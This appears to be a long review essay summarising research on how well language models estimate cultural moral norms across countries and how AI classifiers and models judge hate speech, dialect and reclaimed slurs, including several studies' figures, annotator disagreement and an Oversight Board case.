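A model might do better on broad moral values than on the specific everyday norms that reflect them. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari tested this for six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes the method. The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated moral statements from 1 to 5. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's age and sex distribution. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, ten times per question, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini Pro. All of these models are now several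 generations old.

The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. To measure the total error for a country, the researchers treated its six average scores as a point in six-dimensional space and calculated the distance to the model's estimate. If a model rated all six values half a point too low, the distance would be √(6 × 0.5²), or about 1.2. The distances were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models' estimates for purity and equality were too low in most countries.

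Zewail and her co-authors call this stereotyping, because people also tend to credit groups like their own with more virtue. But a model could produce a similar pattern just by compressing the differences between countries. If people in a Western country average 3.5 on the scale and people in a non-Western one average 4.1, a model that answers 3.8 for both overestimates the first and underestimates the second by the same amount, without favouring either. The model would clearly be ranking the West as more moral only if it gave the Western country the higher score. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. If respondents in one country choose 5 more readily than those in another, a model that doesn't account for this will appear to underestimate all the first country's values.

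Still, the finding doesn't depend on one questionnaire. The models also did worst on non-Western populations when the researchers repeated the comparison using data from 63 countries and a theory that divides morality into seven forms of cooperation, such as reciprocity and helping family. A moderation system that underestimates how much a community values purity could treat a sacrilegious joke as milder than that community does.

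This is compatible with the models' success with vulgar behaviour, which researchers also associate with purity. A model can correctly estimate that kissing in the street offends more people in one country than in another and still underestimate how much purity matters to people in both.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) reports a result that looks much better for the models. On 19 topics in 55 countries, the best of 20 models gave answers that correlated at about 0.90 with those in the World Values Survey. Models may well do better on these topics than on newspapers and conversation, because people everywhere argue in print about matters such as divorce. But a correlation that mixes topics and countries can be high for the same reason as the correlations within societies in the everyday-norms study. If most countries condemn bribery more strongly than divorce, a model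 that reproduces this ranking gets much of the way to 0.90 without capturing how any two countries differ.

### Asking in the local language

All the main estimates of everyday norms came from English prompts, which might not bring out what a model learned about Turkey, for example, from Turkish text. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. Correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and errors within societies fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points. The estimated differences grew, but in every model they remained smaller than the real ones.

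Larger differences were not always more accurate. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked in local languages, its differences grew from 41% to 82% of the measured size, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. To investigate this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Using each country's own language made the differences match the survey better than English did in two of the models, but not in the other two, which included Claude Opus 4.6.

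Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models recovered the differences between the two countries. The slope relating the estimated differences to the measured ones would be 1 for a perfect model, but it was between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. The language of a prompt can hint at which country is meant, but a prompt's being in Arabic doesn't show how Saudi Arabia differs from Algeria. A moderation system that infers a user's norms from the user's language would have the same problem.

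The older models in the moral-values study did no better. The study surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language and prompted the models in the local languages. According to Dolan, the models still underestimated the moral concern of non-Western populations.

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested the effect of language without naming a country. GPT-4o-mini was asked questions from two large values surveys, in the languages of the original questionnaires, about how justifiable it considered acts such as tax cheating, abortion and divorce. This tests the opinions a model expresses to a speaker of each language, which matter when nobody tells a moderation system whose norms to apply. The answers varied by language, but they differed less between Western and non-Western countries than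 the survey responses did. Differences within each group were about the same or slightly larger. The model condemned tax cheating, fare dodging and bribery almost totally in every language, far more than people did.

### The default is the model's own America

To see what models assume when nobody names a society, Eriksson and colleagues asked them to rate all 150 scenarios without one and compared the ratings with each model's estimates for the 90 named societies. The ratings from GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were closest to their estimates for the United States. Those from Claude Opus 4.6 were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States.

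The default ratings are closer to the model's estimates for the United States than to the country's real survey averages. When the researchers compared the default ratings with the real averages for the 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model. A platform that leaves the community out of its prompt therefore shouldn't expect neutral judgements, or even ones that reliably match American views.

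### Missing knowledge or poor prompting

Eriksson and colleagues cannot tell whether the models lack information about individual societies or have information that the prompts failed to draw out. A model might also have the information that Greece is more permissive than Japan about something, but convert it poorly into numbers. A platform could solve the last two problems with better prompts, but not a lack of information.

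The researchers tried several other prompts. When they asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was, or used a scale from 0 to 100, the estimated differences were still only 41% to 55% as large as the real ones. They also checked whether the models might have described the wrong people, since 70% of the respondents in an average society were students. When they asked GPT-5 about university students instead, its correlation with the students' ratings across societies rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. These failures make it more likely that the models lack the knowledge, but they don't prove it, because the researchers did not try, for example, giving the models a few of a society's real ratings to calibrate against.

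The human averages are also imperfect because the samples were not nationally representative. However, on questions such as belief in God, the samples agreed well with representative surveys, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 across countries. The researchers estimate that a model with perfect knowledge of the sampled populations would reach a correlation of about 0.90 despite sampling noise, far above the 0.23 to 0.33 that the models reached.

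The models may also lack knowledge of how norms have changed over time. The researchers had ratings for 26 societies from a survey conducted between 2000 and 2003, and they asked the models to estimate norms now and twenty years ago. Guessing that every scenario had become more acceptable would have given the right direction of change 56% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65% of the time, and the other three models between 46% and 52%. If models are this poor at recognising how norms have changed over two decades, a platform can't rely on them to notice when a community's norms begin to change again.

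### Giving the model the norm

Telling a model the norm is one way to separate its knowledge of norms from its ability to apply them. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) does this with 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, and GPT-4 turned them into stories without place names. In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. According to the Atlas, this would not be acceptable in Egypt, where a guest should leave a little food to show that there was plenty.

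Each model had to answer "yes", "no" or "neutral", with "neutral" for stories that neither followed nor broke the norm. The researchers varied how much information the model received. At the hardest level it received only the country, at the next it also received an abstract value, such as appreciation for the host's effort, and at the easiest it received the norm itself.

| Information given | Best models | People |
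|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56% | not tested |
| Country and value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| The norm | 81.8% (Mistral), 87.6% (GPT-4) | 95.6% |

GPT-4's score may be inflated because it wrote the stories. The human figures come from only two graduate students, who judged the stories with the norm supplied, and three students each from India, China and South Korea, who judged 12 stories about their own country. Even so, the table suggests that the models' main difficulty was identifying the norm. Supplying the value helped much less than supplying the norm, as one would expect if a single value can support many norms.

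Most of the remaining gap came from the neutral stories. When given the norm, five of the better models averaged 94% on stories that followed it and 85% on stories that broke it, but only 42% on neutral ones, where people scored 98%. In moderation, the equivalent would be a system that treats a rule against insults as relevant to a post that insults nobody. The benchmark's neutral category is debatable, though. In one neutral story, Alex shares lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, and the supplied norm is about complimenting food. A model that answers "yes, acceptable" gets no credit, even though that judgement is sensible.

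Progress since then has been uneven. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 59% on the yes-or-no stories from the same benchmark when the country was not given and 54% when it was. Random guessing would score about 50%. The drop is surprising for a model so good at American norms, and this single result needs repeating before it can carry much weight. But newer models also have trouble with the harder questions in *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from cultural norms. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all scored above 91% on the easy questions and between 50% and 58% on the medium and hard ones.

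Supplying norms still looks like the most promising remedy. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) describes a small model trained to write the relevant cultural norms for another model to use. On a test of 2,315 questions, its norms raised the accuracy of ten of the eleven models that received them. One small model reached 97.7% with these norms and 94.9% with norms written by Claude Opus 5.5. However, generated norms can be wrong, and an outsider would find it hard to spot an error about a little-documented community.

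Some models use information about norms far better than others. *LoSoNA* (2026) tests whether models adapt to the local norms of a group conversation. Adding information about norms to the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 37% to 84% and Claude Fable 5's from 47% to 82%, but GPT-5.5's only from 34% to 37%. The test is small, with margins of error of 10 to 16 points either way, but the difference between the models' gains is much too large to be chance. A community that writes down its norms would still have to check that its chosen model follows them.

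## Judging the same slur in different contexts

Norms also differ within a country, and for slurs they often depend on the speaker. A word that is a greeting between two Black friends can be an attack when a White stranger uses it. Early classifiers scored the word without any information about the speaker.

### Dialect bias

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared Perspective API's toxicity scores for phrases in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans though not unique to them, and their equivalents in general American English. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of the dialect consider both harmless. The researchers also trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier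 wrongly called 46.3% of those in the dialect offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of White users. The second wrongly called tweets abusive at rates of 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

The first classifier's accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was 94.3% on the dialect and only 87.5% on White users' English. The classifier could be this accurate on the dialect and still wrongly flag 46.3% of the tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, because there were few such tweets. Its errors came to 5.7% of the dialect's tweets, so tweets without the "offensive" label could have made up at most 5.7/46.3, or about 12%, of the total.

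The problem came partly from the labels. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in the dialect, workers who saw only the text answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% when the researchers pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Information about the speaker therefore changes people's labels, but the new labels weren't necessarily right. The choice of annotators also matters. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) found that demographic groups differ in how often they want the same comment removed.

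Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019). Xia, Field and Tsvetkov tried to remove it with adversarial training (*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, 2020). They trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from relying on signs of the dialect. This substantially reduced false positives on text in the dialect and barely affected overall performance.

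The bias still appears in common tools. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in standard American English. Some of that gap may come from differences in topic. But even a classifier that ignored dialect would have trouble with reclaimed slurs, because the text often doesn't show whether the author belongs to the group the slur targets.

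### Varying one feature at a time

Newer models can read a screenshot of a post, including the author's name and photograph. Thomas Davidson, who led the five-dataset study, reached an optimistic conclusion in a 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*: such models can take context into account when they evaluate hate speech, and their verdicts can agree with people's. To test a claim like this, researchers need posts that differ in only one respect. *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) describes how to make such posts, simulated to look like screenshots from X.

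| Feature | Versions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive term | None, a generic insult, a reclaimed slur, or a sexist, homophobic, racist or anti-White slur | 7 |
| Swearing | With or without | 2 |
| Text | Ten posts on each of five topics | 50 |
| Author | Ten profiles each of Black women, Black men, White women, White men and anonymous users | 50 |
| Reply from another user | None, agreeing or disagreeing | 3 |
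| Likes | Few or many | 2 |

Every combination appears once, for a total of 7 × 2 × 50 × 50 × 3 × 2 = 210,000 posts. In 2024, a group of 1,854 adults in the United States read a short policy against hateful conduct taken from X and chose which post in each random pair was more likely to violate it. In 2025, three models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4) judged the same pairs under the same policy.

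Because the features vary independently, posts by Black and White authors have, on average, the same amount of swearing and the same number of likes. If judges choose one group's posts more often, the author's apparent identity must be the reason. But that difference alone would not show that the judges understand context. For example, a judge might choose posts containing the reclaimed slur 70% of the time when the author looks White and 50% of the time when the author looks Black. If the judge treats the two groups' posts alike when they contain no offensive term, the 20-point gap is specific to the slur, and the judge is applying a norm about who may use it. A judge who shows the same gap on harmless posts is harsher on White authors in general.

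In the 2025 paper, Davidson compared people's effort, measured in seconds, with the models' effort, measured in reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces before it answers. The paper doesn't estimate how much the identity of a post's author changed anyone's choices. All three models used more tokens on the pairs of posts that took people longer. When both posts contained the same term, or neither contained one, people took 4.5 seconds longer, about 40% of their median time, and each model's token use rose by more than one standard deviation. In its written reasoning about equally offensive posts, Gemini typically noted that both broke the policy and then discussed other details, including the author's identity, the topic and the number of likes.

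It is mildly encouraging that the models reasoned longest where the words didn't settle the matter, and a platform could send a post to a person when the reasoning is unusually long. But two judges can both reason at length about the same pair and choose differently, and the number of likes has no obvious bearing on whether a post is hateful. A choice between two posts also doesn't show what threshold a judge would use for calling a post hateful.

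### One greeting, two authors

Sap and colleagues tested another phrase that a classifier could judge better if it had information about the author. Perspective API scored "What's up, bro!" at 7% and "Wussup" followed by the reclaimed form of the n-word at 90%, which is high enough to trigger a warning at the default threshold of the comment system Talk. Suppose the second greeting appears twice, once under the name and photograph of a Black man and once under those of a White man. It scores 90% both times because the classifier has no information about the author. The flag is a false positive in the first case and may well be correct in the second, but the classifier would raise it regardless of who wrote the greeting.

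A model that sees the profile could allow the first post and flag the second, as many readers would. Not all readers would agree, since members of a group differ over reclaimed words, and annotators in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) relied on the author's assumed identity more for some slurs than for others.

A hypothetical example shows the benefits and drawbacks of using identity in this way. Suppose 1,000 posts contain the word. Black authors wrote 800 of them, of which 760 are friendly and 40 are hostile. Other people wrote the remaining 200, of which 160 are hostile and 40 are acceptable, for instance because they quote a lyric. Seventy percent of both the friendly and the hostile posts by Black authors come from profiles that show the author's race, and the rest are anonymous. A model allows the word if the profile shows that the author is Black and flags it otherwise.

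| Type of error | Flag every use | Allow visibly Black authors |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly posts by Black authors flagged | 760 | 228 |
| Acceptable posts by others flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Hostile posts allowed | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 800 | 296 |

The model makes 63% fewer errors than the classifier. However, it flags every friendly post by Black users who stay anonymous and none by those who don't, so people must reveal their race to get a fair decision. The model also fails to protect the people attacked in the 28 hostile posts, whom the classifier did protect. Anyone can also mislead the model about their race by using someone else's photograph.

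A more careful model would consider the speaker's identity along with the rest of the conversation, but identity might still affect decisions in which it should not count. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compares how often five models refused to write jokes about a group with and without being told the speaker's identity. Claude refused jokes about able-bodied people about 19 percentage points less often when the speaker was blind, and jokes about bisexual people 20 points more often when the speaker was straight. Both changes fit a common norm that gives disadvantaged people more licence to joke about others. But Gemini refused jokes about fat people 21 points less often when the speaker was skinny, which does not fit that norm. Grok's refusal rates hardly changed in any of these cases. Models may treat identity differently when they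 moderate posts than when they write jokes, so a platform would have to test them on moderation.

### Changing the target

Researchers have also tested moderation by changing the identity of a sentence's target without stating who wrote it. Older classifiers could mistake a group's name alone for a sign of toxicity, because such names can appear disproportionately in abusive training examples (*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026). *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) found that some recent language models make the opposite mistake about women.

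Wang and Song used HateCheck, a published set of test sentences in which the same 421 templates appear for each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four models from Chinese developers each had a balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on acceptable ones) above 0.95 on the whole set. For each group, Wang and Song took the share of hateful templates that a model missed and subtracted its average share for the other six groups. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. GLM-5.3-Flash had a gap of 1.6 points, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two of the sentences about women.

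The models' explanations suggest what went wrong. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. The distinction is partly defensible, because people probably say "women like you" in private quarrels more often than "trans people like you", which makes the first sentence a little more likely to be about one person. But that doesn't justify Hy4 missing "Women are just so sickening", which is about women as a group.

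HateCheck's own definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it to the prompt did not close the gap for women. The gap narrowed to 6.7 points in Hy4 and 2.6 in DeepSeek, changes that could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's gap for them grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. So an operator who writes a list of protected groups may weaken protection for a group left off the list without strengthening it for one that is on it.

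In the same tests, models also misjudged context. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 false positives on sentences about Black people. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted or cited hate speech to oppose it, sometimes even while noting that the words were a quotation. A model might also wrongly flag the journalist who quoted a stranger's threat.

### Similar scores, different errors

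Good overall scores can conceal uneven errors on real posts as well as on HateCheck's artificial sentences. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties. They asked both people and language models whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as "anti-immigrant" if both answers were yes.

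Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, a freely downloadable Chinese model, each labelled about 26,000. Researchers trained small classifiers on the human labels and on each model's labels, then tested them all on the same comments, treating the majority human label as correct. In one typical comparison, a classifier trained on 3,800 human labels had an F1 score of 0.726, averaged over the two classes, and one trained on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels scored 0.771. The GPT labels gave better results with three of the four underlying classifiers tested, and they cost $28, compared with $316 for the human labels. Both sets of labels led to about 2.1 false positives for each false negative.

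By these measures GPT-5.2 could replace the crowdworkers. But it labelled comments about border control anti-immigrant 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. Hakimi and colleagues think the models reacted to border vocabulary used in a negative tone, whatever the commenter's stance. This barely affected the overall scores, but it would matter a great deal to someone who mostly comments on border policy.

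Asking two separate questions instead of one fixed some of the other errors. When GPT-5.2 was asked for one overall judgement, it labelled comments about welfare and economic competition anti-immigrant 29 percentage points more often than people did. With two questions, the difference was less than 1 point. The border-control problem persisted with both prompts and both models.

The classifiers trained on model labels also made a larger share of their errors with high confidence. Depending on the classifier, those trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. Platforms that send only low-confidence decisions to human reviewers would catch a smaller share of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels.

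Some of the errors counted here may be reasonable disagreements. Agreement among the six annotators was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 to 0.49). All six lived in Germany and most were white, so they hardly represent everyone who reads these comments. Their majority answer is still a fairly good standard, since an expert who labelled 120 of the comments without seeing that answer agreed with it 88% of the time.

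### The word "you"

Uneven errors can also change what a platform or researcher believes about whole conversations. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared models' labels with those of crowd raters on 1.25 million comments under news articles. Among comments that most raters did not call toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

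People say "you" more often in replies, and more often still in replies to replies. With each level of reply, the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person throughout a 5% sample, about two thirds of the distortion disappeared.

A simple case from the paper shows how errors can create such a trend. Suppose that 10% of comments are toxic at every level and that a model always catches 80% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments at the top of a thread, and one percentage point more at each level below. At level *d*, the share it flags is

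0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.01*d*) = 0.125 + 0.009*d*.

The model's toxicity estimate rises from 12.5% at the top level to 17.9% six levels down, although the actual rate stays the same. If false positives had been equally common at every level, the estimates would have been too high but would have shown no trend.

Better agreement with people doesn't guarantee that this problem is smaller. Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, with a threshold set so that it flagged as many as the crowd did. Its labels agreed with the crowd's better than those of Google's Gemma 3, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance, as alpha does) of 0.31 compared with 0.26. But toxicity still rose with depth in Haiku's labels, while it fell in both Gemma's and the crowd's.

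Among comments in which no rater found anything wrong, Haiku's flag rate rose from 8% without "you" to 43% with four or more uses of it. The models may be detecting some hostility that the raters missed. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, though most people would be insulted to receive it. Insulting someone directly is also arguably worse than insulting someone who isn't there. But missed insults are unlikely to explain so large an increase, and they can't explain the article recommendation. On a platform, the error would most affect people who reply to one another and forums made up of long exchanges.

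Haiku's distortion among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level when Yue and Vance also showed it the comment being answered. Context seems to have affected people very differently. Raters who saw the comment being answered called 1.2% of a subset of the replies toxic, while the original raters, who had not seen it, called 7.2% toxic. These were different groups of raters, so context may not account for the whole difference.

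## Reclaimed slurs and disagreement within communities

Members of the same group often disagree about whether a platform should remove a post containing a reclaimed slur, even when they make the same assumptions about its author. This casts doubt on the assumption, made by most tests of moderation, that a community would agree on a verdict if its members had enough context.

### Camaraderie and pride

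The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two ways that members of a group reclaim a slur used against them. In pride reclamation, they use the word to express pride in their group and present it as an acceptable name for the group, as many people now do with "queer". In insular reclamation, of which the n-word is the standard example, members use the word among themselves to express camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a name for the group.

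Insular use, such as friends greeting each other with a slur, is harder to moderate than pride reclamation because the speakers seldom state their friendly intent. Pride reclamation is often public, and the intent is often clear from the text of a banner or caption.

### Three slurs and 21 annotators

For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Christina Chance and colleagues collected 300 posts from Twitter and existing hate speech datasets, with 100 posts each for the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (an insult for women). They recruited Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women through three networks for AI researchers, and 21 completed the task. Each annotator chose one slur and answered seven questions about each of its posts, such as what kind of reclamation it showed, whether the use was derogatory and whom it targeted. Two of the questions asked whether a moderation model should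 report the post as hate speech, one supposing that the post's author belonged to the group the slur targets and the other supposing that the author did not.

| | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, average of all seven questions | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Alpha, whether the use is derogatory | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Would report if the author is in-group | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Would report if the author is out-group | 56% | 56% | 54% |
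| Alpha, reporting an in-group author | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Alpha, reporting an out-group author | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Annotators wanted to report far fewer posts when they imagined an in-group author, and the difference was largest for the n-word. But even when they assumed the same author identity, they disagreed 83% as often as they would have by chance (alpha = 0.17).

The researchers report that annotators agreed slightly more about in-group authors than about outsiders, at 0.18 against 0.15 on average. The n-word accounts for the entire difference. For the other two slurs, annotators agreed less about in-group authors.

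The negative alpha for outsiders' use of the n-word may reflect firm, opposing views among the annotators about whether an outsider's use of the word is always hate speech, rather than confusion. If three of six annotators reported all 100 posts and the other three reported none, alpha would be about −0.20, even though each person was following a clear rule.

Other disagreements were about what a post meant. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad", with the b-word for "women". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose album *Lemonade* came out in 2016, another thought it was nonsense, and they gave the post opposite labels. All the annotators of a post agreed on the kind of reclamation for only 3% to 7% of posts, and for 11% to 13% when the researchers merged pride and insular use into one category.

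The seven interviews also suggest that people can disagree about who belongs to the "in-group". One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word and regarded it as the language of gay men who are not trans. For this person, a gay man's friendly use of the word comes from outside the group, though a dataset would probably label both of them "LGBTQIA+". Another interviewee wondered whether sparing one member harm by removing a post was worth the harm to members who use the word themselves, and concluded, "I don't know what a better world would be like."

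### What made people want to report a post

The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the annotators' reporting decisions. It relied most often on the supposed group membership of the post's author, which is unsurprising because each post appeared twice in the data with only that detail changed. Two other prominent features were whether the annotator found the use derogatory and whether the slur referred to the post's author.

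A second analysis looked at what made annotators change their decision when the supposed author changed. Reclaiming a slur with pride had this effect for all three slurs. Compared with posts discussing identity, annotators were 56 percentage points more likely to change their decision when a post quoted the n-word, but 14 points less likely when it quoted the b-word. They seem to have cared more about who was quoting the n-word than who was quoting the b-word, so a platform can't safely write one rule for quoted slurs. However, these estimates are based on very few people. The researchers write that the estimates are not statistically significant, although their table marks many of them as significant.

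### Whom Perspective API took the author to be

Perspective API gives a post the same score whoever wrote it. The researchers compared its score for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would report the post if the author were in-group, and with the share who would report it if the author were an outsider. The average gap was 0.30 for in-group authors and 0.22 for outsiders, so overall the scores were closer to annotators' judgments of posts by outsiders.

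Most of this difference again comes from the n-word, where the gap was 0.42 for in-group authors and 0.14 for out-group authors. The gaps were almost equal for the f-word (0.31 and 0.30), and for the b-word the scores fitted in-group authors slightly better (0.18 and 0.22). Perspective API scored no post containing the n-word below 0.40. One post used the word to express amazement that somebody had "DOUBLED DOWN", and its score was 0.73 higher than the share of annotators who would report it from a Black author. People report outsiders more, so a classifier that scores every use of a word highly will fit out-group authors better even if it does nothing like guessing who the author is.

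The study has other weaknesses. Its annotators all came from AI research networks, and the researchers say they were not seeking a representative sample. They also give conflicting numbers of annotators. One passage gives nine for the b-word and six for the f-word, and another reverses these, though the totals in the tables match the first version. The researchers used a toxicity classifier to help choose posts with very high or very low scores, so posts with scores in between are missing. Most importantly, annotators saw only the text, without a profile, a thread or any replies. Readers who knew the people involved might agree more. The study also tested only Perspective API, which is about to close, and no language models.

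### Language models and the limits of a majority label

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight possible replacements on the same 300 posts. Four were general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation, including Meta's LlamaGuard 3. Agreement between each system's verdict (reclaimed or derogatory) and the annotators' majority answer ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Answering "reclaimed" every time would have been right for about 59% of posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only with a prompt that defined both terms. WildGuard, a system designed to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

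Definitions helped some models and made others worse. For Google's ShieldGemma, the researchers added a sentence to the policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, it fell by 0.15 and 0.13 respectively, so the model became more lenient towards both uses without getting much better at distinguishing them.

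Besides the definitions, the two prompts for the general-purpose models also differed in what they included about the author. The longer one told the models to assume that the author was in-group, as the annotators had, while the shorter one did not mention the author. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking the models the same question that the annotators had answered.

Nearly every system had a negative kappa on the n-word. Chance and Chang take this as evidence that moderation systems are worst at recognising the language of Black communities. That may be true, and a system that flags all reclaimed uses certainly harms the people who write them, but kappa is a poor test of it here. When the annotators judged whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed at all, in either sense, their agreement was no better than chance (alpha = −0.025). Luck therefore largely determines which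 posts get a "derogatory" majority, and even a model with an excellent grasp of how Black Americans use the word would score close to zero. The alphas were higher for the f-word (0.10) and the b-word (0.21), and the models did best on the b-word.

A larger test shows the same pattern. MultiPRIDE was a contest in which 19 teams built systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in three languages. Five native speakers labelled each of its 4,983 posts (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*). The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and whether they identified as LGBTQ+. The score below is the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed and other posts, and a system that always answered "not reclaimed" would get between 0.45 and 0.48.

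| Language | Alpha | Share of posts reclaimed | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.60 | 19% | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 15% | 0.78 |
| English | 0.16 | 9% | 0.64 |

The systems did best in Italian, where people agreed most. Three languages are too few to prove a connection, and Italian also had the most reclaimed examples to learn from and easier words. Every test post containing an altered spelling of one Italian slur was reclaimed, while "trans" appeared in 5 reclaimed posts and 451 others. A system could do well on such posts without learning anything about context. Still, an alpha of 0.60 shows that people can agree more about reclaimed slurs than the annotators of the 300 English posts did.

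In a second round, teams could also use each post author's profile biography for Italian and Spanish posts. More than half of the systems entered in both rounds did worse with the biographies, and none improved by more than about 0.03. Many biographies contained only generic phrases like "Music lover". Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, built a system around the likelihood that an author was LGBTQ+. Its best scores were 0.86 in Italian and 0.70 in Spanish, no better than the organisers' simple baselines.

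Chance and colleagues oppose this approach on principle, because predicting users' identities supports surveillance. Their objection is especially strong in countries that punish people for being gay, where a platform's list of probably gay users could endanger everyone on it. Author information helped so little in the contest that a platform would be taking that risk for little or no gain.

The best English system used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and GPT-4o is older. Newer models do well when the right answer is clear, as they did in Wang and Song's tests on HateCheck. But HateCheck assigns one correct label to each sentence, so its results are weak evidence of how models handle posts that members of the group concerned disagree about.

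### Five reviews of one Instagram post

Human moderators also struggle with reclaimed words. In November 2021, an Instagram account devoted to queer Arab culture posted a series of pictures, each showing an Arabic word used to demean effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the user had been abused with one of the words and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Moderators then reviewed the post five times, according to *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation.

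| Review | Reason for the review | Moderator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A report for nudity or sexual activity | Took no action |
| 2 | A report for sexual solicitation | Removed the post as hate speech |
| 3 | The user's first appeal | Restored it |
| 4 | A report for hate speech | Removed it again |
| 5 | The user's second appeal | Kept it down |

All five moderators were fluent in Arabic. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice its removal and asked for an internal review. The Board called the removal a clear error because Meta's rules allowed people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, and to quote hate speech in order to condemn it. Meta could not explain the mistakes because its moderators did not record their reasons. Its detailed guidance was available only in English.

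The case is better evidence of unreliable moderation than of a divided community. The caption stated the user's purpose, and the rules had an exception that covered it. The first moderator may not have considered the slurs, because the report was about nudity. A language model that received the caption and the exceptions together might well have judged this post correctly.

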